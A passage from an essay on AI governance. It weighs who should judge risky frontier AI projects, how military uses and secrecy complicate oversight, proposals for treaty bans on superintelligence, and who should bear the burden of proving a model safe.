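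A government agency could make the judgement instead, if it had the expertise. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, originally included a new state body for frontier models. Anthropic persuaded legislators to remove it, arguing that its mandate was vague and that it might harm start-ups and independent developers. Anthropic preferred to hold companies liable for the harm they caused, so that a company that doubted a risk could ignore it but would bear the consequences if it was wrong. Saunders replied that everyone else would bear them too. He expects the first AI catastrophe to come from a company that miscalculated a risk or didn't believe in it, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that sees no danger.

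Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude the companies from the decision. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they argue that a plan for avoiding extinction is no plan if it fails when one chief executive refuses. They want governments to listen instead to independent researchers and to experts on chips and data centres. But the companies know things about their models that nobody else knows, so a regulator should still question them. It can hear their evidence, as a court hears a defendant's, without giving them a vote.

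### Governments as developers and customers

A government that judges AI companies may also be building AI or buying it from them. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU countries insisted on keeping control of national security. A system that also has civilian uses is not exempt, but outsiders may be unable to check what a secret system is for. The government may then be the only judge of its own project, and a public notice cannot solve that problem.

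*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) discusses the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to explain how Claude should behave. Anthropic said that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. In February, the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. According to several news reports, the military kept using Claude in its campaign against Iran because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove.

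Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting more forcefully than any other major AI company, but thinks the use of AI to choose bombing targets should depend on legislatures, treaties and voters rather than on one chief executive's courage. The dispute also suggests caution about leaving every judgement to the executive branch of government, because a department that wants a model for a war is as poor a judge of its safety as a company that wants to sell it.

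Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published report on how a model helped testers design a virus could help a terrorist do the same. But governments have sometimes kept secrets even from legislators. In 1944 officials told a few leaders of the US Congress about the atomic bomb project, and those leaders arranged the money without telling most of their colleagues what it was for.

Congress reached a compromise for intelligence work in the 1970s, when it set up committees in both houses to receive secret briefings. The president must report covert operations to these committees, but in exceptional cases may tell only eight senior members of Congress. Congress could use a similar committee to oversee military AI, but legislators who hear about a project in secret may be unable to ask independent scientists whether what they have heard is true. The committee would therefore need its own technical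 staff with security clearances.

Yudkowsky and Soares think oversight would not be enough. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* calls for treaties that would also ban governments from building superintelligence. They do not want a low bar for state intervention, but they think superintelligence clears any reasonable bar. They also argue that a ban need not be intrusive if it comes soon, because building a leading model still takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

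A ban that covers armies as well as companies is more consistent than one that exempts armies. If the danger is that nobody can control the system, good intentions don't make it safe, whether an army or a company builds it. The broader ban is harder to enforce, though, because a government cannot order a rival country to open its laboratories. Nuclear inspections offer a partial model. Most countries declare their nuclear material to an international agency, whose inspectors check the declarations, but the major nuclear powers have accepted far less inspection of their weapons programmes.

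### Who has to prove what

The evidence about a borderline project is often inconclusive, and what happens then depends on who has the burden of proof. The project stops if the developer has the burden and can't show that it is safe enough, but continues if the regulator has the burden and can't show that it is too dangerous.

The developer is usually better placed to produce the evidence, since it has the model, the staff who built it and the test results. It also stands to profit, while others would bear much of the harm. And if the harm is irreversible, a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken approval. OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, proposes that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would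 be a "safety case", the kind of structured, evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet be as rigorous as those industries.

The main objection is that nobody knows what would count as proof. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) explains that the established methods for nuclear plants assume engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption does not hold for a general-purpose model that people use for almost anything. The EU's code of practice asks developers for "state of the art" methods without defining them, so a regulator could reject any application it disliked or accept a thick report that proved nothing. A December 2026 proposal from OpenAI has a similar gap. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate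 at each new threshold, but the company did not say where the first threshold should be or how to pass it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

Holding a model back can also hurt people. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its restrictions would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security flaws. If criminals get a similar model elsewhere, the delay will leave those organisations worse off.

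These are good reasons not to demand certainty, but they don't show that the burden belongs on the regulator. How much doubt is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit *b* if it is safe and a loss *L* if it is dangerous, and *p* is the chance that it is dangerous. On average, the release does more good than harm only if *p* is below *b*/(*b* + *L*). That limit is 50% if the loss would be as large as the benefit, and 0.1% if it would be 999 times as large. Showing only that the model is probably safe would be enough in the first case but far from enough in the second.

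Saunders proposed a stricter test, requiring developers to have overwhelming evidence of net benefit, with benefits perhaps ten times the harms. A reader objected that such a wide margin would stop most honest and responsible developers from ever taking this kind of risk, but conceded that this might still be a good policy. Saunders then dropped the ratio and suggested requiring something like 95% confidence that the decision does more good than harm, after allowing for the decision-maker's own bias. A company that is 95% confident before making that allowance would fail this test.

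The burden of proof can also shift as scrutiny becomes more demanding. Police in many countries need less evidence to stop a suspect than to search a house, and a court needs far more to convict. Similarly, a regulator should need very little evidence to ask for a notice and only a reasonable suspicion to order a full review, because a mistake at either point only delays the developer and costs it some money. If the review leaves a serious chance of mass death, the developer should have to resolve the doubt before it continues. It may be able to do so by changing the project. OpenAI initially gave Astra's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, which reduced the danger without withholding the whole model.

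The rule for missed deadlines also determines who bears the burden of proof. Under American merger law, companies may go ahead if officials do nothing before the waiting period ends. A drug company, however, may not sell a drug while its application is pending. The merger rule is suitable for a talking doll, since parents should not have to wait years because an agency is short of staff. For a model that might kill everyone, an unanswered application should count as a refusal.
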